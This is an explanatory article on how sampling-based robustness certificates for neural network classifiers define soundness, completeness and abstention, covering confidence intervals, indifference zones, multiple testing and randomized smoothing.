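# Soundness, completeness and refusal in sampling-based robustness certification

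## What does a robustness certificate based on sampling claim?

Robustness certification is the attempt to guarantee that a neural network will keep its answer when its input changes a little. Some methods prove this mathematically from the network's internals. Sampling-based methods instead run the network on many randomly altered copies of an input and draw a statistical conclusion from the results. Different random copies might have led to a different conclusion, so a sampling-based certificate always carries some risk of being wrong.

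The networks are mostly classifiers. A classifier takes an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and computes one number for each label it can assign. The last layer usually rescales these numbers to be positive and sum to one, and people read them as confidence scores. The label with the highest score is the network's answer. A perturbation is a change to the input, and the perturbation size ε is the largest change considered. *RoMA* (Levy and Katz, 2021), which introduced a sampling method of the same name, measures this change pixel by pixel, so no single value may move by more than ε. An adversarial input lies within ε of a correctly classified input but receives a different label. Levy and Katz count such an input as a failure only if the wrong label's score reaches a confidence threshold τ (δ in their notation), because they argue that a safety-critical system should warn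 its operator anyway when the top score is low.

### Three claims under one name

"Robust" can mean quite different things here. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) notes that research communities do not use "robustness", "certification" and "verification" consistently.

Worst-case robustness, the strictest reading, means that no input within ε of the original, however odd, receives a different label.

Probabilistic robustness allows some inputs to make the network fail but limits how common they are. It needs a distribution, which is a rule for drawing perturbed inputs at random, such as uniformly from everything within ε. The violation probability p is the chance that an input drawn by this rule makes the network fail. The certificate claims that p is at most θ, the largest value the user will accept. *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (2026) interprets such a probability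 as a long-run frequency over independent perturbations. Because p depends on the distribution, a certificate that doesn't name its distribution makes no definite claim.

A robustness certificate based on sampling applies to a smoothed version of a network, not to the network itself. The smoothed classifier adds random noise to many copies of the input, runs the network on each copy and returns the most frequent label. The claim is that this majority vote stays the same for every input within a certain radius. This is a worst-case claim in form, but it holds only with high probability because the vote shares are estimated from a sample. It also doesn't imply that the label is correct. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) describes a useless classifier that still earns a certificate for every input, because it always favours the same label with a constant expected vote of 0.75.

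A network can be probabilistically robust without being worst-case robust. Suppose a network has two inputs, each of which may move by up to 0.1 in either direction. The perturbed inputs then fill a square with sides of 0.2 and an area of 0.04. Suppose the network fails only in one corner of it, a square with sides of 0.01 and an area of 0.0001. A uniform draw lands in that corner with probability 0.0001/0.04, or 0.25%. If the user accepts a failure probability of up to θ = 1%, the network is probabilistically robust, but it is not worst-case robust because it fails on some of the allowed inputs.

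The two standards can rank networks in opposite orders. Baluta, Chua and colleagues (2020) illustrate this in *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* with two classifiers around the same input. The first classifier's nearest failing input is farther away, but most of the region within ε fails. The second has a failing input close by, but few failures overall. The first is therefore more robust when measured by distance to the nearest failure, and the second when measured by density of failures. Only the second classifies the input correctly after smoothing.

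Which standard matters depends on where the perturbations come from. Levy and Katz have in mind scratches on a camera lens and disrupted communications, which aren't chosen to cause errors, whereas an attacker searches for perturbations that do. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) therefore excludes malicious attacks from what a RoMA certificate covers. Natural faults can also differ from the sampled perturbations, since a scratch is hardly a uniform draw from all small changes to an image. The certificate applies to real lenses only to the extent that the chosen distribution resembles what happens to them.

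### What a formal verifier returns

Formal verification aims at worst-case robustness. A verifier is a program that takes a network, a set of allowed inputs and a property, and looks for either a proof that the property holds on the whole set or a counterexample. Sometimes it finds neither and returns "unknown" or times out.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, give the usual definitions. A verifier is sound if every property it returns as true is true, and complete if it returns "true" for every true property. Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, describe soundness as having no false positives and completeness as having no false negatives. Either is easy to achieve alone, but achieving both is hard. A program that always returns "unknown" is sound. As Szász and colleagues point out, a search for adversarial inputs is complete if it returns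 "true" whenever it finds none, because no search can find an adversarial input where none exists.

*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives an example of how an "unknown" result arises. Let x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1. One layer computes x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, and the next adds the two results. The sum is 2x₁, which lies between −2 and 2. Interval arithmetic, the verification method that needs the least computation, tracks only the range of each intermediate value. It treats the two values as independent and gives a range of −4 to 4 for their sum. This contains the true range, so the method is sound, but it cannot prove that the output stays below 3, even though it does.

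A complete verifier would now split the inputs into smaller regions, or fix the state of individual neurons, and compute the bounds again for each case. Given enough time, this either proves or disproves robustness. But the number of cases can grow exponentially, and the problem is NP-complete for networks built from the common ReLU unit, which outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise.

In the field's annual competition, a tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, gets nothing for "unknown" or a timeout, and loses 150 points for an incorrect result (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). A tool therefore gains on average from giving an answer only if that answer is more than about 94% likely to be right. Missing answers are fairly common. For one benchmark, the winning tool,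 α,β-CROWN, ran 60,000 checks on image classifiers trained to be certifiable, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per check. It timed out on 2,994 of them, about 5%, and on 14% of the checks for the worst of the six networks.

Verifiers also give wrong answers. The competition counted one for α,β-CROWN and 94 for NeuralSAT, which finished fourth, though the count includes violations reported without a valid counterexample. Evidently, a method that is sound on paper can be unsound in code. Szász and colleagues show that even a correct proof about the idealised network can fail for the deployed one, because computers round numbers and the order of additions changes the result. They built networks whose harmful behaviour appears only in a particular deployment environment. A sampling method that runs the deployed network in its actual environment at least tests the network that will be used.

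### Why sample

The more usual reasons for sampling are access and scale. Most formal verifiers need the network's weights, but the owner of a commercial model may allow outsiders only to submit inputs and read outputs. Levy and Perl treat this black-box access as the normal situation for a regulator. Current formal verifiers can handle networks larger than the few thousand neurons that Levy and Perl give as the limit. Vorobyov and Ilyushin report a complete proof for an image classifier with 19 convolutional layers, but verification can still require a lot of memory. In one of their tests, computing bounds for a network with a single very wide hidden layer took nearly 27 gigabytes on one graphics processor.

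*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) states that any sound verifier with black-box access, which sees only a network's inputs and outputs, must in the worst case query every input in the domain before it can certify them all. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If each may shift by up to two brightness steps either way, there can be 5 to the power of 3,072 perturbed images, a number with more than 2,100 digits. Without further knowledge of the network, sampling therefore cannot support a claim of worst-case robustness, only a claim about how often violations occur. When SobolBox, a sampling tool that entered the verification competition, finds no violation, it can still return the verdict that formal verifiers reserve for a proof. The tool's description in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP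 2025)*, labels that verdict "high-confidence but unsound".

### Counting failures

The statistics rest on independent draws. Each perturbed input must come from the same distribution whatever the earlier draws were, and the network's response to one input must not depend on the others. Every draw then fails with the same probability p, like the toss of a biased coin, and the number of failures K in n draws follows the binomial distribution:

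P(K = k) = C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n draws fail. The formula does not depend on the network's size or design.

*ProCerDCL* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on sampling-based checks of compiled networks, shows that if the true violation probability is 1%, then 100 independent draws contain no failures with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. A clean run of 100 is therefore poor evidence that a network fails less than 1% of the time.

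A confidence interval shows how uncertain an estimate of p is by giving the values of p under which the observed result would not be too surprising. After no failures in 100 draws, the one-sided 95% interval runs from zero to just under 3%, because if p were at that upper limit, the chance of seeing no failures would be 5%. The 95% is the interval's coverage, which means that someone who repeatedly computes such intervals, with valid assumptions, will capture the true value at least 95% of the time. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, stress that coverage describes a long sequence of intervals and not any single one, so this particular interval does not necessarily have a 95% chance of containing p.

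A hypothesis test uses the same calculation but starts from the hypothesis that the network is too unreliable, say that p is at least 1%. The tester calculates how probable a result at least as good as the observed one would be if p were exactly 1%, the mildest case the hypothesis allows. This probability is the p-value (unrelated to the violation probability p), and for the clean run of 100 it is 0.37. The tester rejects the hypothesis only if the p-value is at or below a cut-off fixed in advance, often 0.05. Because 0.37 is far above 0.05, no certificate follows. A clean run would need at least 299 draws to meet that cut-off.

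The p-value of 0.37 does not mean there is a 37% chance that the network is unreliable. A large p-value is also not evidence for the hypothesis under test, since the same clean run would fit a violation probability of 0.01% even better. Greenland and colleagues add that a p-value tests every assumption behind the calculation at once, including independence, so a small one does not show which assumption is wrong. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a review of 55 studies, found these misreadings widespread even among people with advanced statistical training. They matter especially for a method like RoMA, which produces a score only after a test finds nothing wrong with one of its assumptions.

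Sampling can never establish with certainty that p is at most θ. As *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) observes, a finite sample supports only a statement about the probability of being right about a probability. A full certificate for probabilistic robustness therefore states that p is at most θ under the given distribution, and that the procedure used issues a false statement with probability at most α. The threshold θ limits failures among perturbed inputs, while the error budget α limits how often the random draws may lead to a false verdict.

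### A false guarantee and a missing answer

Suppose a method certifies a network at θ = 1% if 100 draws show no failure, and otherwise issues no verdict. If a network's violation probability is 2%, twice what the user accepts, the method still certifies it 13% of the time, giving the user a false guarantee. If the violation probability is 0.5%, which is within the user's limit, the method fails to certify the network 39% of the time. Requiring 299 draws without a failure reduces the chance of certifying the first network to about 0.2%, but raises the chance of withholding a certificate from the second to 78%.

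## What do soundness and completeness mean when the evidence is random?

A formal verifier is sound if every property it certifies holds. A sampling method can meet that standard only by never certifying a network, because a non-robust network may pass by luck. Soundness therefore needs a new definition when the evidence is random, and papers have adopted several. A method can be sound under one definition and unsound under another.

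### The definitions in use

Li and colleagues give the definition closest to everyday use. Their method, ProCerDCL, returns a positive verdict (p is at most θ), a negative verdict (p is above θ + η) or no verdict. It counts as sound if two conditions hold for every network and every distribution of inputs:

P(positive verdict and p > θ) ≤ α

P(negative verdict and p ≤ θ + η) ≤ α

Li and colleagues write δ for the error budget α. Only the draws are random, since p is fixed but unknown. If a network has p above θ, the first condition limits the chance of a positive verdict to α. If p is at most θ, the condition holds automatically because a positive verdict would be true.

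Neither condition limits refusals, so a program that refuses every query without running the network is sound, as is a formal verifier that always returns "unknown". Li and colleagues acknowledge this and separately measure how often ProCerDCL reaches a verdict.

PROVERO, the earlier tool by Baluta and colleagues, has a different formula for soundness. In the same notation it reads:

P(positive verdict) ≥ 1 − α if p ≤ θ

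P(negative verdict) ≥ 1 − α if p > θ + η

Here the always-refusing program fails because it never gives the required answers, so the formula combines soundness with completeness. The sentence that introduces the formula in the paper covers only soundness. It says that the result is correct with probability 1 − α "when" the procedure produces one, which is trivially true of a program that never produces a result. The difference doesn't affect PROVERO, which always answers. Its pseudocode includes a third outcome, None, but no sample can lead to it because the cut-offs for "yes" and "no" coincide. The difference does matter if the definition is applied to a method that can refuse.

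A positive verdict from PROVERO is also weaker than it may seem, because it is evidence only that a network's violation probability p is at most θ + η, not θ. Suppose θ is 1%, η is 0.5% and p is 1.4%. Neither line of the formula applies, so PROVERO could certify the network every time and still be sound. The formula restricts positive verdicts only when p is above 1.5%, where PROVERO must return a negative verdict with probability at least 1 − α. A user who needs evidence that p is at most θ can enter θ − η as the threshold, but then has no assurance that PROVERO will certify networks with p between θ − η and θ.

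| Definition | p ≤ θ | θ < p ≤ θ + η | p > θ + η |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROVERO | positive verdict with probability at least 1 − α | no requirement | negative verdict with probability at least 1 − α |
| ProCerDCL | negative verdict with probability at most α | each verdict with probability at most α | positive verdict with probability at most α |

Levy and Katz use "sound" and "complete" more loosely when they describe RoMA. RoMA records the highest score that any wrong label receives on each perturbed input, fits a normal curve to these scores, and calculates how often a score would exceed τ from the curve rather than by counting failures. This works only if the scores are at least roughly normally distributed, so RoMA checks them with the Anderson–Darling goodness-of-fit test. If the scores fail, RoMA rescales them with a power function (the Box–Cox transformation) and tests them again.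 If they fail again, it refuses to give an estimate. Levy and Katz call the resulting estimates sound because the test keeps RoMA from treating a non-normal distribution as normal. They call RoMA incomplete because the rescaling sometimes fails.

This kind of soundness concerns an assumption behind the estimate and guarantees little about the estimate itself. Even if the scores were exactly normal, RoMA would still have to estimate their average and spread from a finite sample. The definition contains no θ or α, and it doesn't limit how far off the result may be or how often. Completeness also has a different meaning here, since a version of RoMA that produced an estimate for every network would be complete even if every estimate were badly wrong.

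Statisticians have a stricter standard for methods that return an estimate. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, call a method sound if its interval contains the true value with at least the stated probability and is no wider than a chosen limit. The width limit excludes the interval from 0 to 1, which always contains p but gives the user no information, much as PROVERO's formula excludes constant refusal. Budde and colleagues also require the stated coverage for every possible true value. Some common intervals reach it only on average over all values of p, so a user whose network has one of the badly covered values gets less coverage than stated.

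### The indifference zone

PROVERO's gap between θ and θ + η comes from statistical model checking, which simulates a randomly behaving system many times to test whether it has some property often enough. *Statistical Model Checking* (Legay and Delahaye, 2010) explains why the field needs such a gap. A test can reject a system that meets the requirement or accept one that doesn't, and a test that must always answer cannot keep both risks small for systems arbitrarily close to the threshold.

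The probability of a positive verdict changes smoothly with p. If a test certifies networks with p = 1% at least 99% of the time, it must also certify networks with p = 1.0001% more than 1% of the time, because the two kinds of network produce almost identical samples. PROVERO's formula requires a certificate almost every time at p = θ, while ProCerDCL's allows one only rarely when p is just above θ, so no method can satisfy both at any useful α.

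One solution is to tolerate errors in a zone near the threshold. *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses with Confidence Limits* (2010) credits this idea to the statistician Abraham Wald and adds that the zone should be so narrow that a wrong decision inside it has no practical importance. *Probabilistic Verification of Discrete Event Systems Using Acceptance Sampling* (Younes and Simmons, 2002) applied the idea to checking simulated systems. Its zone extends equally far on both sides of the threshold, whereas PROVERO's lies entirely above it. The model checker PRISM lets users set the zone's half-width and the two error limits.

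Wang, Nalluri and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Model Checking for Hyperproperties*, instead assume that the true probability lies outside the zone. This seems riskier than treating the zone as a range of values between which users are indifferent. Users may decide that 1.4% is as acceptable to them as 1%, but nobody can check an assumption about the network without already knowing roughly what p is.

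A method can also refuse to give a verdict. *Error control for probabilistic model checking* presents a statistical method that limits the probability of error "under any circumstances" by sometimes reporting an undecided result. Earlier statistical methods could limit it only outside the indifference zone. ProCerDCL follows the same principle. If p is 1.2%, then "p is at most 1%" and "p is above 1.5%" are both false. Li and colleagues therefore count either verdict as an error inside the band and intend the procedure to refuse there. Both of their conditions apply inside the band, so the definition alone would allow a total probability of false verdicts of 2α. In their procedure the total stays within α, because either error can occur only if the same confidence interval misses p.

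The strict rule makes more sense for safety certificates, because a user who takes θ from a safety requirement is presumably not indifferent to networks that exceed it. But under this rule, a negative verdict on a network with p = 1.2% counts as false, even though the network exceeds the user's limit, because the verdict claims an excess of more than half a percentage point. Soundness doesn't require the margin, since a method that could refuse could choose between "at most 1%" and "above 1%" and still keep its errors within α. Li and colleagues need the margin to limit the number of draws. At θ = 1%, η = 0.5% and α = 1%, their test stops after at most 22,105 draws, and this cap rises towards infinity as the margin shrinks to zero.

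*Confirming the Null* (2024) defends undecided outcomes on logical grounds. If a test fails to reject a false hypothesis and the tester concludes only that the hypothesis is still possible, that conclusion isn't false, and the test was merely indecisive. Textbooks call this a type II error, as though the tester had accepted the hypothesis. The paper distinguishes indecisiveness from "decisive error" and defines decisive power as the probability of reaching a decisive result at a given true value. Completeness with random evidence can likewise be treated as a curve that gives the probability of a true verdict at each value of p.

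### How often a good network gets its certificate

A method that certifies a network at θ = 1% if 459 draws show no failure, and otherwise refuses, is sound in ProCerDCL's sense with an error budget of α = 1%. This is because a network with a violation probability of exactly 1% passes with probability 0.99⁴⁵⁹, or 0.992%, and a worse network passes less often. With 458 draws, the first network would pass with probability 1.002%, slightly above α.

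Its completeness is poor. A network with p = 0.5% fails half as often as the user allows, but has only a 10% chance of a clean run. The chance rises to 63% at p = 0.1% and 96% at p = 0.01%.

Demanding a longer clean run would only make this worse. Extra draws become useful when the rule also tolerates some failures. Legay and Delahaye describe such a rule by two numbers, n and c, and call the pair a single sampling plan. In the present setting the method makes n draws and certifies the network if at most c of them fail. To stay within the error budget, c must be small enough that a network right at the threshold would rarely pass:

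P(K ≤ c) = Σ C(n, k) · θᵏ · (1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ ≤ α, where the sum runs over k = 0, 1, …, c

At θ = α = 1%, the largest permissible c is 10 for 2,010 draws and 33 for 5,000 draws. Every rule in the following table has a false-certificate probability of at most 1%. The last three columns give the chance that a network with the stated violation probability receives a certificate.

| Draws | Failures allowed | p = 0.1% | p = 0.5% | p = 0.9% |
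|---|---|---|---|---|
| 459 | 0 | 63% | 10% | 2% |
| 2,010 | 0 | 13% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 2,010 | 10 | over 99.9% | 58% | 3% |
| 5,000 | 33 | over 99.9% | 95% | 4% |

With about eleven times as many draws, the chance of certifying the network with p = 0.5% rises from 10% to 95%, with no loss of soundness. The network with p = 0.9% hardly benefits. Giving it a 90% chance would take roughly 124,000 draws, because the number required grows with the inverse square of the distance between p and θ. At p = θ exactly, a certificate would be true, but no sound method can issue it with a probability above α, however many draws it makes, because it would then also certify networks slightly above the threshold too often.

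ProCerDCL shows the same pattern. In simulations with a known violation probability p, it reached the right verdict in every run where p was at most θ/2, but refused in 88% to 100% of runs where p was near the threshold.

### What share of certificates is false?

With an error budget of 1%, far more than 1% of certificates can be false. A regulator might apply the 459-draw rule to 1,000 networks, of which 900 have a violation probability just above 1% and 100 have one of 0.5%. Each of the 900 bad networks passes with a probability of just under 1%, so on average up to 9 of them receive a certificate. Each of the 100 good ones passes with a probability of 10%, which adds about 10 more. Up to 9 of the roughly 19 certificates are therefore false.

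The method has kept its promise, which was to certify any given bad network at most 1% of the time. The share of certificates that are false also depends on how many of the networks are bad and how often the good ones pass:

false share = (bad networks × their chance of passing) / (all networks that pass, on average)

The share of certificates that are false depends on how many of the networks are bad, and would have ranged from none if all 1,000 had been good to all of them if all had been bad. It also depends on completeness. Under the 5,000-draw rule, the regulator would still issue up to 9 false certificates, but alongside 95 true ones, so the false share would fall from nearly half to about 9%. A method that refuses most good networks therefore wastes their owners' time and also makes the certificates it does issue less trustworthy, at least when many of the candidates are bad.

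Li and colleagues warn that their error limits are not the probabilities that individual verdicts are wrong. Even specialists can confuse the two. Younes and Simmons first state their guarantee correctly, as a limit on the probability of rejecting a property that holds, but a page later they state it as the probability that a property holds given that the test has rejected it. The second statement does not follow from the first, as the regulator's 19 certificates illustrate. Calculating the second probability requires knowing how common good and bad networks are among those tested, and one cannot learn that from draws from a single network.

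### Certifying many inputs at once

The violation probability p describes a network's behaviour around one input, so a user who cares about 100 photographs needs 100 checks. Suppose p is slightly above θ for every photograph, and each check has an error budget α of 1%. On average, up to one photograph receives a false certificate, and the chance of at least one is up to 63% if the checks are independent. Whether or not they are independent, the probability of at least one false verdict is at most the number of checks times α.

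How to respond depends on what the user wants to claim. A user who wants to claim with 99% confidence that a published list of certified photographs contains no false entry can divide the error budget equally, allowing each check 0.01%. Each check then takes 917 draws without a failure instead of 459, so a budget a hundred times stricter only doubles the number of draws. The greater drawback is lower completeness. At p = 0.1% the chance of a certificate falls from 63% to 40%, and at p = 0.5% from 10% to 1%, unless the user increases the number of draws again and allows some failures.

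The method could instead issue a single certificate that p is at most θ for all 100 photographs, and only if every check succeeds. Each check can then use the full error budget α. If the joint claim is false, p exceeds θ for at least one photograph. That photograph passes its check with probability at most α, so the probability that all 100 pass is also at most α. Completeness still suffers, because one refusal blocks the joint certificate. If p is 0.5% for every photograph, the 5,000-draw rule certifies each one with probability 95%, but all 100 with probability less than 1%.

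Younes and Simmons do the opposite. For a claim that several properties all hold, they divide the budget when the test accepts the claim but not when it rejects it. This follows from their reversed guarantee, because if each accepted property really had a certain probability of being false, those probabilities would add up over the list. Under the guarantee that such tests actually provide, the budget needs to be divided for rejections instead. When ten properties all hold and each test wrongly rejects with probability 1%, the chance that at least one test does so and causes the whole claim to be rejected is nearly 10% if the tests are independent. Legay and Delahaye correctly limit the risk of a false acceptance to the largest of the individual risks, but they limit the risk of a false rejection to the smallest, which this example contradicts.

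Searching for the largest perturbation size that can be certified also involves many checks. In the searches by Li and colleagues, the maximum number of checks per input ranged from 22 to 32, depending on the setting. With an error budget of 1% per check, confidence in the final result is only 68% to 78%. Dividing a 1% budget among the checks restored 99% confidence, required about one and a half times as many draws, and changed the certified size by less than 1%. The extra sampling is modest enough that there seems little reason not to divide the budget. Li and colleagues nevertheless report most of their searches, and those they ran with PROVERO for comparison, at the lower confidence. They also point out that when earlier results have influenced the choice of distribution, the guarantee holds only if the new check uses fresh draws.

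A user who repeats a refused check until it succeeds raises the chance of a false certificate, even with fresh draws each time. A network just above the threshold has nearly a 1% chance of passing the 459-draw test on each attempt, so it has about a one-half chance of passing at least once in 70 attempts.

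## How do methods that only count failures decide when to abstain?

The rules in the last section fixed in advance how many failures a network may have. Most practical methods instead count the failures K in n draws, compute a confidence interval for the violation probability p, and compare it with the threshold θ. They certify the network if the whole interval lies at or below θ, and abstain if any of it lies above θ. The kind of interval and the number of times they compute it determine how often they abstain and whether their errors stay within the error budget α.

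### The exact interval

The standard interval comes from a 1934 paper by the statisticians Clopper and Pearson. Its upper limit U is the violation probability at which a count as low as the observed one would have a probability of exactly α:

P(at most K failures in n draws, if p = U) = α

At any higher p, such a low count would be even less likely, so the interval excludes those values. If there are no failures, the equation gives U = 1 − α^(1/n). Otherwise, a computer solves it numerically. The last section's rule allowing 10 failures in 2,010 draws is equivalent to requiring U to be at most 1% when α is 1%, since 10 is the highest count that meets this requirement.

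A method that also issues negative verdicts needs a lower limit L. It computes L the same way, from the probability of K or more failures, and each limit then gets half of α. Budde and colleagues point out that any interval with guaranteed coverage yields a test with three outcomes: yes if the interval lies below the threshold, no if it lies above, and unknown if it contains the threshold.

The guarantee holds because U can fall below the true p only if K is so low that the probability of a count of K or lower was under α. Whatever p is, such counts together have probability at most α.

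The Clopper–Pearson interval is distribution-free: it is valid however the network's scores are distributed. Each draw either fails or doesn't, so the number of failures in independent draws is binomial whether the scores follow a bell curve, are skewed or have two peaks. A method that uses this interval therefore doesn't need a goodness-of-fit test.

Counting only failures discards information. A wrong label that scores just below the confidence threshold τ counts the same as one that scores almost zero. With α at 1%, a certificate takes at least about 4.6/θ draws, even if none of them fails. For θ = one in a million, that is 4.6 million draws.

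The interval is also somewhat wider than it needs to be. With n draws there are only n + 1 possible counts, each with its own interval, so the coverage can't equal 1 − α for every p and exceeds it for most.

### Intervals that miss their stated coverage

Several popular intervals are shorter because they rely on approximations. The Wald interval, the textbook one, treats the share of failures as normally distributed. After a run without failures, it has zero width and contains only p = 0. A network with p = 0.5% has a 61% chance of producing no failures in 100 draws, so a Wald interval with a stated coverage of 95% contains the true value at most 39% of the time.

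Budde and colleagues also list the Wilson, Agresti–Coull, arcsine and logit intervals as unsound. A version of the Wilson interval with a continuity correction does better, but it still contains p slightly less often than it should at high confidence levels when p is close to 0 or 1. Robustness certification mostly deals with those levels and values.

The Okamoto bound is sound but requires more draws than necessary. Its interval extends √(ln(2/α)/(2n)) on either side of the observed share of failures. Estimating a probability to within one percentage point at 95% confidence takes 18,445 draws with this bound, whereas Clopper–Pearson never needs more than 9,701. The gap is far larger when p is small, because the Okamoto interval has the same width however few failures occur. To certify θ = 1% at α = 1%, the one-sided version needs 23,026 draws without a failure, about fifty times the 459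 that Clopper–Pearson requires.

In *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means*, Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2025) place a band of the same width around the entire distribution of a measured quantity, again without assuming a shape. Unlike the Clopper–Pearson interval, such a band for a network's scores would hold at every confidence threshold τ at once, so a user could choose τ after seeing the data.

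In their earlier paper, Budde and colleagues surveyed the default methods of eleven statistical model checkers. Eight can estimate a probability from a fixed number of draws. Five of those eight use a sound method, and three of the five use the wasteful Okamoto bound. Ten can keep drawing until the interval is narrow enough, but only two do so soundly, both with the Okamoto bound. PRISM defaults to a Student's t interval in both settings, which is unsound for probabilities. The paper is also inconsistent about its own tool, MODES, because the text gives Clopper–Pearson as the new version's method when the user fixes the precision, but the table lists the corrected Wilson interval.

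### Abstention in randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing is the usual name for turning a network into a classifier that takes a majority vote over noisy copies of the input. The standard certification procedure comes from Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. It adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel. With the paper's usual settings, it runs as follows:

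1. Draw 100 noisy copies, run the network on each, and take the most frequent label as a guess.
2. Draw 100,000 fresh copies and count the votes for the guessed label.
3. Compute the one-sided Clopper–Pearson lower limit q for the probability that a noisy copy receives this label, with α = 0.001.
4. If q is at most one half, abstain. Otherwise return the label with the radius R = σ · Φ⁻¹(q).

Φ⁻¹(q) is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability q. It is 0 for q = 0.5 and about 2.3 for q = 0.99. The radius measures the Euclidean length of a perturbation (the square root of the summed squares of all pixel changes), not the largest change to a single pixel.

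The formula for R comes from a worst case. Suppose a share q of noisy copies gets the label and an attacker shifts the input by a distance d. Among networks with this vote share, the one whose share falls the most has a flat boundary between two labels, at right angles to the shift. Its share falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) − d/σ), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, and this stays above one half as long as d is less than R. Cohen and colleagues prove that no larger radius can be guaranteed from the vote share alone. The normal distribution describes noise that the tester generates, so the procedure still requires no assumptions about the network's scores.

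Smoothing fits the scheme of thresholds and violation probabilities if we count a noisy copy that gets a different label as a violation. A certificate of radius R then requires the violation probability p to be at most θ = 1 − Φ(R/σ), which is 16% for R = σ and 2.3% for R = 2σ.

The following table shows the outcome for different vote counts with 100,000 draws and α = 0.001.

| Votes for the guessed label | Lower limit q | Outcome |
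|---|---|---|
| 50,400 | 0.4991 | abstain |
| 90,000 | 0.8970 | radius 1.26σ |
| 99,000 | 0.9890 | radius 2.29σ |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | radius 3.81σ |

With 50,400 votes the label has a majority in the sample, but a label with no true majority could get that many votes with a probability of about 0.6%. This is more than the allowed 0.1%, so the procedure abstains until the label has about 50,490 votes. Abstaining in such a close vote loses little, since even a true share of 50.4% would support a radius of only 0.01σ.

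The last row gives the largest radius that any network can be certified for at this sample size. A network that returned the same label for every possible input would be robust at any distance, but it would still be certified only to 3.81σ, because 100,000 unanimous votes can't rule out a violation probability of 0.007%. Cohen and colleagues give this limit as the reason their curves of certified accuracy suddenly drop to zero at a certain radius. The limit rises very slowly with more draws. They say that a radius of 4σ requires roughly 100,000 draws, but their formula gives about 218,000, and 24 million for 5σ.

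The procedure chooses a label from a first sample and tests it on a second. If it used one sample for both steps, it would always test whichever label happened to come up most often. When two labels are nearly tied, a count that is high by chance would produce a false certificate for the trailing label or too large a radius for the leading one, so the total probability of error could approach 2α. With fresh draws, the procedure tests only the label it has already chosen. If the guess from the first 100 draws is wrong, the second sample almost always leads to abstention.

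Some abstentions would persist no matter how many samples the tester drew. Suppose three labels have true vote shares of 45%, 30% and 25%. The leading label wins the vote, and the full theorem, which also uses the runner-up's share, gives a radius of about 0.2σ. But the procedure abstains because it counts all the other labels together, and their combined share is 55%. Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, recommends using part of α to set a separate limit on the runner-up's share. In one experiment on small colour images, this raised the average certified radius from 0.50 to 0.61.

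Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image. They use a separate, faster procedure to predict labels without a radius. This procedure compares only the two leading labels and abstains unless a two-sided test rules out a tie between them. If only two labels receive votes, 100 draws with α = 0.001 must split at least 67 to 33 for the procedure to return a label. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, it abstained on 12% of images with 100 draws, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

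An attacker's perturbation just inside the certified radius can't change the winner of the vote, but it can make the vote so close that the prediction procedure abstains most of the time. The certificate is still true because it concerns the exact majority, not the procedure's ability to detect it. However, the abstentions would disrupt a system that needs an answer for every input.

### Looking at the data more than once

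A fixed sample size wastes draws on easy cases. Voráček gives the example of an input for which 10 draws already show that certification is hopeless, but the standard procedure still makes another 99,990. In the opposite case, 100,000 draws narrowly fail to settle whether the input can be certified, and the tester would like to add more but has already used the whole error budget.

Computing an ordinary interval after every batch and stopping as soon as it supports a verdict can push the error rate above α. Suppose a tester with θ = 1% and α = 1% uses the one-sided Clopper–Pearson limit, which allows no failures in 459 draws, one in 662 and two in 838. The tester checks at each of these points and continues only if the network hasn't passed. Each check alone would pass a network just above the threshold at most 1% of the time, but the probability that the network passes at least one check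 is about 1.6% after the second and 2.0% after the third. This probability approaches 1 as the network's failure rate gets closer to the threshold and the number of checks grows without limit.

Most of the tools that draw until an interval is narrow enough went wrong in this way. The model checker UPPAAL SMC uses Clopper–Pearson intervals in both of the settings that Budde and colleagues examined, but it is sound only when the number of draws is fixed. When it instead draws until the interval is narrow enough, it tends to stop sooner at some observed shares of failures than at others, because the interval's width depends on that share. With a stated coverage of 90% and a half-width of 5 percentage points, the actual coverage fell below 90% for some values of p.

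One repair is to plan the checks in advance and split the error budget among them, which works even though the checks share draws. According to Voráček, Horváth and colleagues did this for smoothing in 2022, with checks after 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 120,000 draws. Their method abstains if the last check fails. Splitting the budget equally leaves little for the early checks, where most easy inputs could be settled.

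The allowed error probability α need not be split equally between checks, and the number of checks need not be finite. Voráček makes the k-th check after 2ᵏ draws and allows it an error probability of α/(k(k + 1)). Over infinitely many checks these sum to α, so the total never exceeds α however long the tester continues. Doubling the sample between checks keeps the number of checks small, and the latest interval always uses more than half of the draws so far. The intervals form a confidence sequence, which means that they all contain the true value at the same time with probability at least 1 − α. The tester can therefore stop at any moment, for any reason, and the current interval is still valid.

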